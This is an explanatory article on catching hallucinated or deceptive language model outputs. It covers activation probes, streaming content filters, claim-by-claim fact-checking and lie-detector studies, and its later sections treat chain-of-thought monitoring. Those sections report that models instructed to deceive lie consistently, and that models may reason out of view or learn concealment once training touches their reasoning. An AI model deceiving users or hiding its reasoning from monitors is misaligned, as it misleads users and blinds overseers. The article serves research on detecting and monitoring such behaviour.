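# Detecting false or deceptive language model outputs before users see them

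## What happens between a question and the words on the screen?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots and AI search summaries run on such models, and their answers are about equally fluent whether they are right or wrong. A plausible statement that is false or unsupported is called a hallucination. A statement counts as a lie only if it is false and the best available evidence indicates that the model holds the opposite belief. Researchers build detectors for both and want them to act before anyone reads the error. But most services stream their answers, showing each word or word fragment as soon as the model produces it, so a check on the finished text can come too late.

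A user preparing a legal argument might ask a chatbot for a court case that supports one of its points. The answer might be several paragraphs long and mostly sound, but cite a case in the middle that no court ever decided. The citation could still give the parties, year, court and number in the proper format.

Something similar reached the High Court of England and Wales in October 2026. A senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) had relied on a nonexistent case, *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, when she decided to keep prosecuting a child. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), her written record mentioned the case three times, and the Guardian understood that it came from an AI response during an internet search. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error did not change the outcome. The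 headline of Rose (2026), *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, indicates that the CPS had previously put a fictitious case before the court.

Courts now see such citations often enough that people keep count. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, and Vaquill (2026) found 2,184 of them there as of 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases the same month. Specialist legal tools that retrieve real documents before answering also hallucinate. Varun Magesh and colleagues put these tools' hallucination rates at 17% to 33% in 2025, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

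### From prompt to token

Software first cuts the user's question into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and swaps every token for a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through the network's layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what each layer does. An attention block gathers information from the current token and the tokens before it, a feedforward block transforms the result, and the layer adds the output of both to the vector it received:

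h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention output + feedforward output

These vectors are called the model's activations, and one run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The fairly small model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. It therefore produces about 131,000 numbers for each token, counting one vector per layer.

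Attention only looks backwards, so the last position in the prompt is the only one with access to the whole of it. The prediction comes from there. The model turns that position's final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software samples a token from those probabilities, sends it to the screen, appends it to the input and starts another forward pass. The probability of a whole answer is then a product, which Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark for hallucination detectors, take as their starting point:

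P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × P(t₃ | question, t₁, t₂) × …

None of the probabilities multiplied together here measures truth. A true continuation gets a high probability only to the extent that training has made it likely.

Suppose the answer to the legal question has reached "R v J [2024] EWCA Crim", which has to be followed by a number. If training has left a matching case in the network, most of the probability may fall on the right digits. If not, the probabilities still add up to one and nearly all of that total falls on digits, so sampling picks some anyway. The model could have declined to name a case at the start of the sentence, but now it is continuing a citation. Once the number is in the text, every later token depends on it, and the next paragraph may well summarise the facts of a case that does not exist.

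### Where a detector can read

The earliest point at which a likely error can be detected is before the first answer token, from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. For *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024), researchers had models answer each question five times. They labelled a question "known" if all five answers were correct and "unknown" if all five were wrong, then trained small classifiers to predict the label from the activations alone. Accuracy rose quickly from the early to the middle layers. A warning at this stage can reach the user before any of the answer appears. But it applies to the question as a whole, so if an answer contains thirty names and dates, it gives little help in finding the two that are wrong.

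A detector can read the activations at every token while the model writes the answer. However, the model computes a token's own activations only when it takes that token as input, in the forward pass after the one that produced it. A detector that scores the digits of a citation from their own activations is therefore always one pass behind the sampling, and a service that displays tokens immediately will have shown each digit before the detector can score it.

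Token probabilities are available a little sooner, when the model samples each token. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses two such signals as baselines: entropy, which is high when many continuations were plausible, and perplexity, which is high when the model gave its chosen token a low probability. Both are ambiguous. An even spread of probability over the digits of a case number is suspicious, but an even spread over adjectives mostly means that several would have fit.

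Many models also write out their reasoning before the answer, called a chain of thought, and a monitor can read that too. The model generates this reasoning token by token, as it does the answer, and may leave out what actually led to the answer. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, led models to choose wrong options by marking those options with a star. When asked to explain, the models gave reasons from the subject matter and did not mention the star.

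The finished text comes last. Checking at this stage is slowest, but a checker can compare the text with the outside world. Looking up *R v J* in a case-law database settles whether the case exists, which reading activations cannot do.

Where someone can check for false or deceptive output depends on their access to the model. Li and colleagues divide detectors into black-box methods, which use only text, gray-box methods, which also use probabilities, and white-box methods, which need activations or other internal signals. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) reports that commercial interfaces commonly expose token probabilities but keep internal states closed. A law firm using a model through such an interface can check the text and perhaps the probabilities, but only whoever runs the model can read the activations.

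### Four ways to mislead the same user

A model makes an honest error when it has, in effect, learned something false. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama and Chicago often appear together in training text, and the model follows the association. The legal equivalent would be citing a famous case for a point that people often wrongly attribute to it.

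A guess looks the same on the page as a recalled fact. In an example from Cheang and colleagues, a model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", although it has nothing stored about any Brenda Johnston. The model's activations can contain a sign that the answer is a guess, even though the text doesn't. The invented citation is probably a guess too, but nobody could tell that from the citation itself.

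Hopkins and colleagues illustrate a lie by giving a model the role of media relations specialist at a drug company. They tell it about a recall over possible contamination and push it to talk about a packaging defect instead. When a user asks why the recall happened, the model answers that a packaging defect triggered it. The researchers still consider role-play ambiguous, since the model may represent itself as voicing a character. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a stricter rule for its main test, counting a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise answers correctly. Both approaches require finding out separately what the model believes.

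The remaining case contains no false statement. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) takes it from an American perjury case, *Bronston v. United States*. Bronston was asked whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts, and he replied that the company had had one in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but it hid the fact that he had also had personal accounts. A chatbot would mislead the legal user in the same way if it cited a real, favourable judgment but left out that a higher court had overturned it. Models can produce such answers on request. Given two examples, the small open model Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading truth for 74 of Berger's 97 questions.

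### A probe and its score

The simplest detector that reads activations is a linear probe. Obeso and colleagues write it, for each token, as

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the token's activation vector at one chosen layer, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. To train the probe, researchers collect activations from text they have already labelled true or false and adjust w and b until the scores match the labels as well as possible. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 values to fit, compared with billions in the model.

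In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on language model activations to label sentences as true or false. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. The following example uses ten statements with made-up probe scores, where a high score means "probably false", to show what readers can and can't learn from figures like these.

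| Statement | In fact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529 is a real decision | false | 0.92 |
| Hippopotamuses are carnivores | false | 0.81 |
| *Bronston v. United States* is a real decision | true | 0.71 |
| Mount Everest is in Peru | false | 0.66 |
| Zurich is in Switzerland | true | 0.31 |
| Barack Obama was born in Chicago | false | 0.23 |
| Manta rays swim | true | 0.18 |
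| Barack Obama was born in Honolulu | true | 0.12 |
| Paris is the capital of France | true | 0.09 |
| Water contains hydrogen | true | 0.05 |

The detector flags any statement that scores above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags the top four rows. These include three of the four false statements, so recall is 3/4, or 0.75. They also include one of the six true statements, so the false positive rate is 1/6, or about 0.17. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on false statements (3/4) and the accuracy on true ones (5/6), which is 0.79 here. A detector that never flags anything would be right about six of these ten statements, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing. Azaria and Mitchell's test sentences were half true and half false, so accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal for them.

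Lowering the threshold to 0.2 lets the probe catch all four falsehoods but adds a second false alarm, over Zurich. Raising it to 0.75 eliminates the false alarms but halves recall.

AUC (AUROC in many papers) is the chance that a randomly chosen false statement scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, so it does not depend on a threshold. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the false statement scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 0.875. Hopkins and colleagues prefer AUC to accuracy because a detector that ranks cases well can still have poor accuracy if its threshold is in the wrong place. However, a live service has to pick a threshold, and AUC alone is not enough to work out how many false alarms that threshold will produce.

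### Why an honest error leaves so little to find

In the table, the probe misses the error about Obama's birthplace. The score is made up, but it illustrates a real pattern. A probe can only detect differences that are present in the activations. When a model recalls a fact correctly, its early layers build a representation of the subject, its middle layers carry that information to the last position, and its upper layers extract the answer. If the model has learned a false association, the same steps can produce "Chicago". The error is then a mismatch between what the model learned and the facts, and the activations may contain no sign of it.

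Cheang and colleagues tested this on 12,293 fill-in-the-blank questions. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of attention from the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A large change meant that the answer relied on a learned association with the subject, while a small change meant that it was closer to a guess. LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 errors by association and 7,381 guesses. Probes separated guesses from correct answers with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93. For errors by association, the AUC was only 0.58 to 0.69, so even the best probe ranked an error and a correct answer in the wrong order about three times in ten. Using the probability of the answer token to separate these errors from correct answers gave an AUC of 0.49, which is about chance.

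Errors by association are the nearest measured match to honest errors, but the match is imperfect because a strong association with Chicago does not prove that Honolulu is missing from the network. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separate errors in which the model lacks the right answer from errors it makes despite having it, and find the second kind common across models and datasets. If the right answer is stored in the model, a detector has at least something to compare with the output, which it lacks if the model has learned only the falsehood. Cheang and colleagues studied short factual completions from two small open models, so their exact figures may not carry over to a long legal answer from a much larger system.

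For a public service, the more worrying result is that errors by association, which probes are worst at catching, were most common on the subjects people are most likely to ask about. They made up 1% of answers about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 14% of answers about those with the most, while guesses fell from 94% to 34%.

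## Can checking the finished text keep falsehoods from users?

It can if the service holds the text back until the check has finished, and not otherwise. The argument that such a check always comes too late has three premises:

1. The service releases text as the model writes it.
2. The check needs the finished text.
3. A later correction does not undo what the user has already read or acted on.

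If all three are true, the user sees the falsehood before anything can stop it. But a service can hold text back until it passes a check, which is known as gating. The first premise is then false, so the argument works only against checks made after release. According to OpenAI's *Streaming responses*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, unless the developer switches on streaming, the interface sends nothing until the model has written its entire output.

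A check doesn't always need the finished text, at least for harmful content. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor trained on 29,000 prompts and responses with labels on individual tokens. It performed about as well as detectors that read whole responses, although it read only the first 18% of the tokens on average. Harmful answers are often recognizable early, but a falsehood may appear later without warning. In a 600-token legal answer, the first 18% is 108 tokens, which may contain no hint that the model will invent a case number at token 150. A check for truth can still start before the answer ends, but it needs a complete claim. As Obeso and colleagues point out, that means waiting for whole sentences.

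Whether a later correction helps depends on what the reader does in the meantime. A record like the CPS prosecutor's takes more than a few seconds to write, so a warning soon after her search might have reached her before she finished. But someone who pastes the citation into an email and closes the window would never see the warning.

### What waiting costs

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot writes a 600-token answer at 60 tokens a second and completes a false citation at token 150. Checking the whole answer takes 5 seconds.

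If the service streams the answer and checks it afterwards, the citation appears after 2.5 seconds, the answer ends after 10 and the check ends after 15. The citation has then been on the screen for

(600 − 150)/60 + 5 = 12.5 seconds

before any flag. If the service gates the answer, the citation never appears, but the user waits

600/60 + 5 = 15 seconds

for the first word. A faster check helps only up to a point. Even if it took no time at all, the citation would stand for 7.5 seconds without gating, and the first word would take 10 seconds with it.

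A compromise is to check the answer in chunks of 50 tokens and show each chunk once it passes. Each chunk takes 0.83 seconds to write. Suppose each check also takes 5 seconds, but several can run at once. The first chunk then appears after 5.8 seconds and the last after 15. The false citation is in the third chunk, whose check ends after 7.5 seconds, so the user sees the first 100 tokens but not the citation. If the service can run only one check at a time, the twelve checks take a minute. With half-second checks, the first chunk would appear after 1.3 seconds and the last after 10.5, which is close to ordinary streaming.

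Smaller chunks give the checker less context. If the citation came ten tokens later, it would be split across two chunks, and neither would contain a complete citation to look up. Including the end of the previous chunk in each check solves that problem, although the user would already have seen the first half of the citation. A sentence such as "Three later judgments followed it" is harder to check, because the name of the case may be 200 tokens back. A checker could reread everything written so far, but that would take more computation as the answer grows.

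Even then, a checker that reads an answer in chunks cannot detect omissions until the answer is complete. An answer that cites an overturned judgment misleads only if it never mentions the overturning, and the third chunk does not show whether the ninth will mention it.

Waiting for the check matters more when a program acts on the output. Suppose the chatbot passes its text to software that submits a court filing as soon as it receives a complete citation. If the software submits the filing after 2.5 seconds and the check flags the citation after 15, deleting it from the screen doesn't undo the filing. The service can make the software wait for the check while still streaming the answer to the reader. OpenAI likewise tells developers who request moderation scores to review them before showing the output or taking "downstream actions".

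### How providers check streamed text

By default, Microsoft's Azure service holds text in a buffer, runs its filters and then releases the text in chunks, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. Customers can instead choose an asynchronous filter, which checks the text in the background while users see each token immediately. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending content. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 250 tokens, or 4 seconds at the speed in the example.

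One of Microsoft's sample exchanges shows the delay. A user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the service sends them token by token. A later message reports protected material somewhere between characters 65 and 1,056, and the stream stops. Microsoft strongly recommends that applications handle such late messages, for example by redacting text already on the screen. Microsoft (2023) initially limited the feature to approved customers because users could see such material before it was flagged, but all customers can now turn it on.

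Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers the same choice. The default mode holds each chunk of text until the scan is complete. The asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately and, once it finds a violation, blocks only the chunks that follow (*Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*). AWS's agent service checks text every 50 characters by default, an interval shorter than most sentences (*StreamingConfigurations*, 2026).

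According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the company's guardrail software by default sends each chunk of text to the user before checking it. The chunks are 200 tokens long and overlap by 50. A low-latency configuration reduces the chunks to 50 tokens and the overlap to 20, but it also releases the text first. Developers have to change a setting to have each chunk checked before release. One of NVIDIA's examples includes a hallucination check with the default order, so a user of that configuration would read an invented citation before the software flagged it.

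OpenAI's built-in moderation returns scores for a streamed response only after the full output is available, and OpenAI warns that partial text may be harder to evaluate. Anthropic runs classifiers during the stream and can stop an answer partway. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the developer's application must detect the stop and reset the conversation, and the sample response still contains the text written before the stop. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) notes that most deployed guardrails inspect a response only once it is complete.

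Nearly all of these filters look for harm. OpenAI's categories are harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and a polite paragraph about *R v J* falls under none of them. Microsoft's *Content filter annotations* lists one filter that comes closer to checking truth, groundedness detection, which compares an answer with documents that the developer supplies. In mid-2025 Microsoft offered it only for streamed answers in four regions. A false answer can still pass this check if the documents are wrong.

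### Checking claims against a source

The most direct way to find a falsehood in finished text is to look up every claim. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. The sentence "In *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction" contains at least three: the case exists, the Court of Appeal decided it in 2024, and the court quashed a conviction. The score of a text y is the share of its atomic facts A that a chosen source C supports:

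f(y) = (number of facts in A that C supports) / (number of facts in A)

Splitting sentences into separate facts matters because sentences are often partly right. Min and colleagues had models write biographies and checked them against Wikipedia. Sentences from the 2023 version of ChatGPT averaged 4.4 facts each, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. On average, 58% of the facts in a ChatGPT biography were supported, compared with 71% for a search-assisted system from Perplexity. Facts later in a text were more often unsupported, and the researchers suspected this was partly because earlier errors led to new ones. That is a reason to stop an answer at its first error instead of correcting it at the end.

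Human checkers cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated the procedure with retrieval and a language model. The automated scores came within 2 percentage points of the human ones. But these scores are averages for a whole model, so wrong verdicts in opposite directions can cancel out. To block a false citation, a service needs the right verdict on that citation. The formula also weights every fact equally, so a legal answer with 19 supported facts and one invented case scores 95%.

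SAFE (2024) extends the method beyond biographies and uses Google Search as its source. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes three steps before the search: a model extracts claims, rewrites vague references so that each claim makes sense alone, and drops claims irrelevant to the question. The developers of VeriScore, a rival method, objected that the relevance step also removes many claims that a search could have verified. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and gives the extracting model the whole response so that the model can resolve vague references.

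Checking an answer this way takes many calls to models and search engines. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran SAFE on answers that averaged 465 words, or roughly the 600 tokens of the running example. Per answer, SAFE made 94 searches and 125 model calls, and those calls produced about 23,000 tokens, nearly 40 times as many as the answer itself. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written misinformation, the cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, while checking it cost more than 20 cents. Web searches made up about two-thirds of the checking cost on average. At that benchmark's price of 2.5 cents a search, SAFE's 94 searches would cost $2.35 per answer.

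*VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how long it takes to check a response's claims against search results. For a typical response of 14 sentences, the fact-checking method VeriScore took about 100 seconds, making 14 calls to extract claims, 23 searches and 23 calls to verify the claims. The researchers then trained a small model to extract and verify the claims in a single call, with one search per sentence. This cut the total to about 23 seconds, most of it spent searching, but they still considered the method poorly suited to real-time use.

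Running the calls in parallel saves more time. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that FActScore took 198 seconds when run serially and 10.6 seconds in parallel. The table uses these times in the running example instead of the illustrative 5 seconds.

| Check | Time for the check | Citation on screen before a flag, if streamed | Wait for the first word, if gated |
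|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative check | 5 s | 12.5 s | 15 s |
| FActScore, parallel | 10.6 s | 18.1 s | 20.6 s |
| VeriFastScore | 23 s | 30.5 s | 33 s |
| VeriScore | 100 s | 107.5 s | 110 s |
| FActScore, serial | 198 s | 205.5 s | 208 s |

The table is only a rough guide because the measured texts differed in length, and those in the VeriFastScore tests were mostly shorter than 600 tokens. Faster models and search services will shorten these times. Still, the 5-second check in the example was optimistic.

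A slow check can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues tested how well several pipelines judged whether each sentence was supported, counting a sentence as unsupported if the evidence contradicted it or was insufficient. Because of SAFE's cost, they ran it only with the small model GPT-4o-mini, and its average balanced accuracy was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Their own method, ElementCheck, had the best overall results. On their general-knowledge test set, ElementCheck with the newer GPT-5.1 flagged 80% of the unsupported sentences but also 33% of the supported ones. With GPT-4o-mini, it flagged 56% of the unsupported sentences and 13% of the supported ones.

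In the same experiments, extra time was better spent on a second search than on more results from the first. A simplified version of ElementCheck caught only 16% of the unsupported sentences with a single round of search and ten results per sentence. Doubling the number of results lowered that to 11%, possibly because irrelevant snippets distracted the verifying model. A second search aimed at the parts of the sentence still in doubt raised it to 52%. Because this second search depends on the results of the first, running everything in parallel cannot remove the delay.

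### Asking the model again

Some checks use no outside source. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) has the model answer the same prompt several times and tests whether the other answers agree with each sentence of the first. The idea is that a model's answers stay consistent when it has learned a fact and vary when it is guessing. If a lawyer asks five times for a supporting case and gets five different names, at least four are probably wrong or irrelevant.

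Comparing words alone would exaggerate the disagreement, because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, first groups the sampled answers by meaning. It then measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning c, and the sum runs over all the meanings. A simple version estimates p(c) as the share of samples in each group. Suppose a model answers ten times where Brenda Johnston was born, with four answers for Portland, three for Chicago, two for Denver and one for Boston. Then

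SE = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

Suppose the model answers ten times where Barack Obama was born, and writes "Chicago" five times, "Chicago, Illinois" three times and "He was born in Chicago" twice. Entropy over the exact wording would be 1.03. But all ten answers mean the same thing, so the semantic entropy is 0, the lowest possible value, even though the answer is false. Repeated sampling catches guesses but misses errors that the model makes consistently. It also misses consistent lies. For example, a model instructed to blame a drug recall on packaging may do so in all ten samples.

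Ten samples cost about ten times as much as one answer, plus the cost of comparing up to 45 pairs. The service can generate the samples at the same time, so the delay grows less than the cost. No two long answers will match as a whole, so the checker has to compare them claim by claim, which takes more work. The version for long answers that Obeso and colleagues used detected invented entities less well than a linear probe did.

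*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of model calls by asking only about key facts in the text. The method checks whether one model's answers agree with each other and with those of different models. A different model can expose an error that the first repeats every time, unless that model has learned the same error.

### A second model as judge

The check of meaning that takes the least compute is to give the finished answer to a second model and ask whether it is true. If the second model returns only a verdict, it reads the answer in one pass and writes a few words, so it can finish much sooner than a pipeline with dozens of searches. A more detailed verdict is harder to get from a single call. When Rajendhran and colleagues gave GPT-4o search results and three worked examples, and asked it to list and verify every claim in a text, it missed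 more than 70% of the claims that VeriScore had found. Newer models would probably do better, but listing every claim also takes time because the output is long.

Without search results, a judge can check the answer only against what it has learned. Suppose a model gets 100 out of 1,000 facts wrong, and an equally able judge also gets 100 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the judge would share only about 10 of the model's errors and could catch the other 90. If the judge is a copy of the model, it may share all 100. Two different models fall in between, because developers train them on much of the same public text. The judge can therefore learn the same false association between Obama and Chicago and approve the answer.

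The judge may have no record of an invented citation such as *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, but it also has no record of many real judgments, particularly obscure or recent ones. It will therefore reject some real cases if it rejects every case it doesn't recognise, and it will accept the fake if it accepts every citation in the proper format.

Search can supply the missing facts, but they help only if the models in the pipeline handle them correctly. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of automated fact-checking, warns that a hallucination at any stage can make the whole process unreliable. A model might extract a claim that isn't in the answer, or misread a page that refutes the answer.

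### When a lie and a mistake read the same

One model might write "A packaging defect triggered the recall" because its instructions are to hide a contamination problem, and another because the only document it has is a press release that blames the packaging. The first model is lying and the second is mistaken, but a checker that receives only the sentence must give both the same score, even with more time or a larger judge model.

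If a checker can also read the model's instructions, an order to hide contamination would be strong evidence of a lie. But a model that deceives because of something it learned in training has no such order in its prompt. Token probabilities might differ between a model lying on instruction and one repeating a press release, although the model can be equally confident in both cases if the instruction is clear.

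If a search turns up the regulator's notice about the contamination, the notice shows that both models wrote something false, but not what either model represented as true when it wrote the sentence.

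## What can be read inside the model that the text does not show?

The two models that blame a recall on the packaging write the same sentence but compute it from different inputs, so their activations should differ. Azaria and Mitchell's true-or-false classifier was an early test of whether a detector can use such differences. They tested it on topics absent from its training data, so it could not score well just by memorising which words went with which label. But they built most of the sentences from tables of facts. The classifier therefore learned how a model processes false sentences supplied by someone else, and a model may process its own mistakes differently.

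Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied answers that models had written themselves. Earlier detectors had mostly read the last token of the prompt or of the answer, but the researchers found the strongest signal in the tokens that spell out the answer itself. In a legal citation, these would be the digits of the case number, not the full stop after them. The researchers also had models answer each question many times and used a probe to choose among the answers. The probe helped most on questions where the model usually gave a wrong answer and only occasionally the right one. In those cases, the activations held information about the right answer that the model's usual output did not show. However, probes trained on one kind of task often did poorly on another.

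### How a model comes to answer or decline

Some of this information concerns whether the model recognises a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, or feature, tends to be active for one recognisable concept. The researchers gave Google's Gemma 2 models the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. Some features were active for names whose details the model could recall, whatever the type of name, and others were active for names it could recall no details about.

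The researchers then changed the activations to see what the features did. Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of the model decline questions about famous players, while adding the "known" direction made it invent details about players who did not exist. The features came from the base model, before chat training, so chat training probably reused an existing mechanism to teach the model when to decline.

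*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. If the name in the question is familiar, known-entity features suppress that group, and other parts of the network supply the answer. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer for Michael Batkin, an invented name, because nothing suppresses the default. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model said quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

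The mechanism can also misfire without any interference. When the researchers asked the model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of a famous paper by other people. His familiar name was probably enough to suppress the default, even though the model could not recall a paper he had written. By then it had begun to answer, so it produced the most plausible title. An invented judgment could arise in the same way, since the court and the citation format are familiar and only the number is missing.

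A service could read the known-entity features at the end of the prompt, before the model writes the first word of its answer. This would help with Michael Batkin but not with Karpathy, because the features indicate that Karpathy's name is familiar and the question was about something else.

### How much do activations add?

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026) measures how much a lie detector improves with deeper access to a model. The researchers recorded conversations in which four open models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, judged whether statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection were true. The system prompt either asked for a truthful answer or told the model to deceive. They used at least 5,000 conversations per model, and no statement appeared in both the training and the test set.

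The detectors were small neural networks. At the lowest level of access, a detector received only the words of the question and the reply. The next level added eight numbers summarising the reply's token probabilities. Higher levels provided activations averaged over the reply, first from the layer nearest the output and then from layers further in. The researchers also varied the number of training conversations. The average AUC was as follows.

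| What the detector reads | 100 training conversations | 3,000 training conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Activations from one layer as well | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A detector given activations and 100 examples did slightly better than one given thirty times as many examples but no activations. Nearly all the benefit of activations came from the first layer the detector could read, which added 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

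These figures probably overstate how much information the activations contain beyond the text. The text-only detector used compressed word counts, without word order, and had at most 30,000 parameters, so it could hardly have stored facts such as whether manta rays swim. The activations came from a model with billions of parameters that had already processed the statement, so part of the gain may come from general knowledge that a large judge model could apply to the text alone. Another part may come from the system prompt, which the model received but the text-only detector did not. The researchers acknowledge that the activations may partly reflect the instruction to lie.

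The gain from full access also depended on the model. Full access raised the AUC by 0.08 on Gemma, where the reply text alone already gave 0.91, and by 0.21 on Mistral, where the text alone gave 0.78. A regulator or customer who used the Gemma result to decide how much access a lie detector needs would get the wrong answer for Mistral.

The researchers then tested the same detectors on other kinds of lies, without retraining them. In one setting, a user stated a harmful purpose and the model falsely denied knowing the answer. In another, the same kind of pressure led the model to change its usual answer. In a third, the model claimed the opposite of its established description of itself. With full access and the most training data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 on the original kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. On the changed answers, the AUC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, about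 the same as guessing.

Training on more of the original lies made this slightly worse for most models when the detector read activations, but not when it read only text and probabilities. On the changed answers, detectors did best with token probabilities and got worse as activations were added. The researchers suggest that the detectors had fitted details specific to the first kind of lie. If so, the activations contained extra information, but much of what the detectors learned from it was about being told to deceive. That would still help with the drug company's chatbot, which is told to deceive, but less with a model that had learned to deceive during training.

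### Reasoning that the model writes out

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, and every later forward pass takes that text as input. Each pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in a row. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and continue from them. A monitor therefore has the best chance of finding bad intentions in the chain of thought when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning.

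A model can invent a case number or falsely blame a recall on the packaging without first working anything out in writing. For short falsehoods like these, the chain of thought may contain nothing useful, even if the model writes out most of its reasoning on harder problems.

In late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic warned that models' reasoning on harder problems was becoming less visible too. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that would make monitoring harder: solving problems without a chain of thought, and controllability, which is roughly how far a model can shape its written reasoning on demand. Base models that predicted text better also reasoned better without a chain of thought, as did models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could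 increase controllability. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but still expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability. Two days after the card's release, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers thought the model reasoned less in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

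Lindsey concludes that tools for reading activations have become more urgent. Anthropic's interpretability team builds such tools, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but OpenAI's results also support it. Neither company's statement shows how much reasoning goes unwritten in ordinary use. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps may still write them out when it has room.

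Training can also make written reasoning less trustworthy. If the reward depends on what the chain of thought contains, a model can learn to write reasoning that scores well without changing its behaviour. By Anthropic's own account, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, affecting Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that this significantly lowers confidence in the models' written reasoning. The argument requires only that the training could have taught the models to conceal things, not that it did.

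### Turning activations into sentences

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. In 2026 Anthropic published two tools that turn activations into words without requiring researchers to choose a property in advance.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. They train one copy, the verbalizer, to take a single activation vector and write a description of it. They train the other, the reconstructor, to recover the vector from the description alone. Training makes this error as small as possible:

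error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

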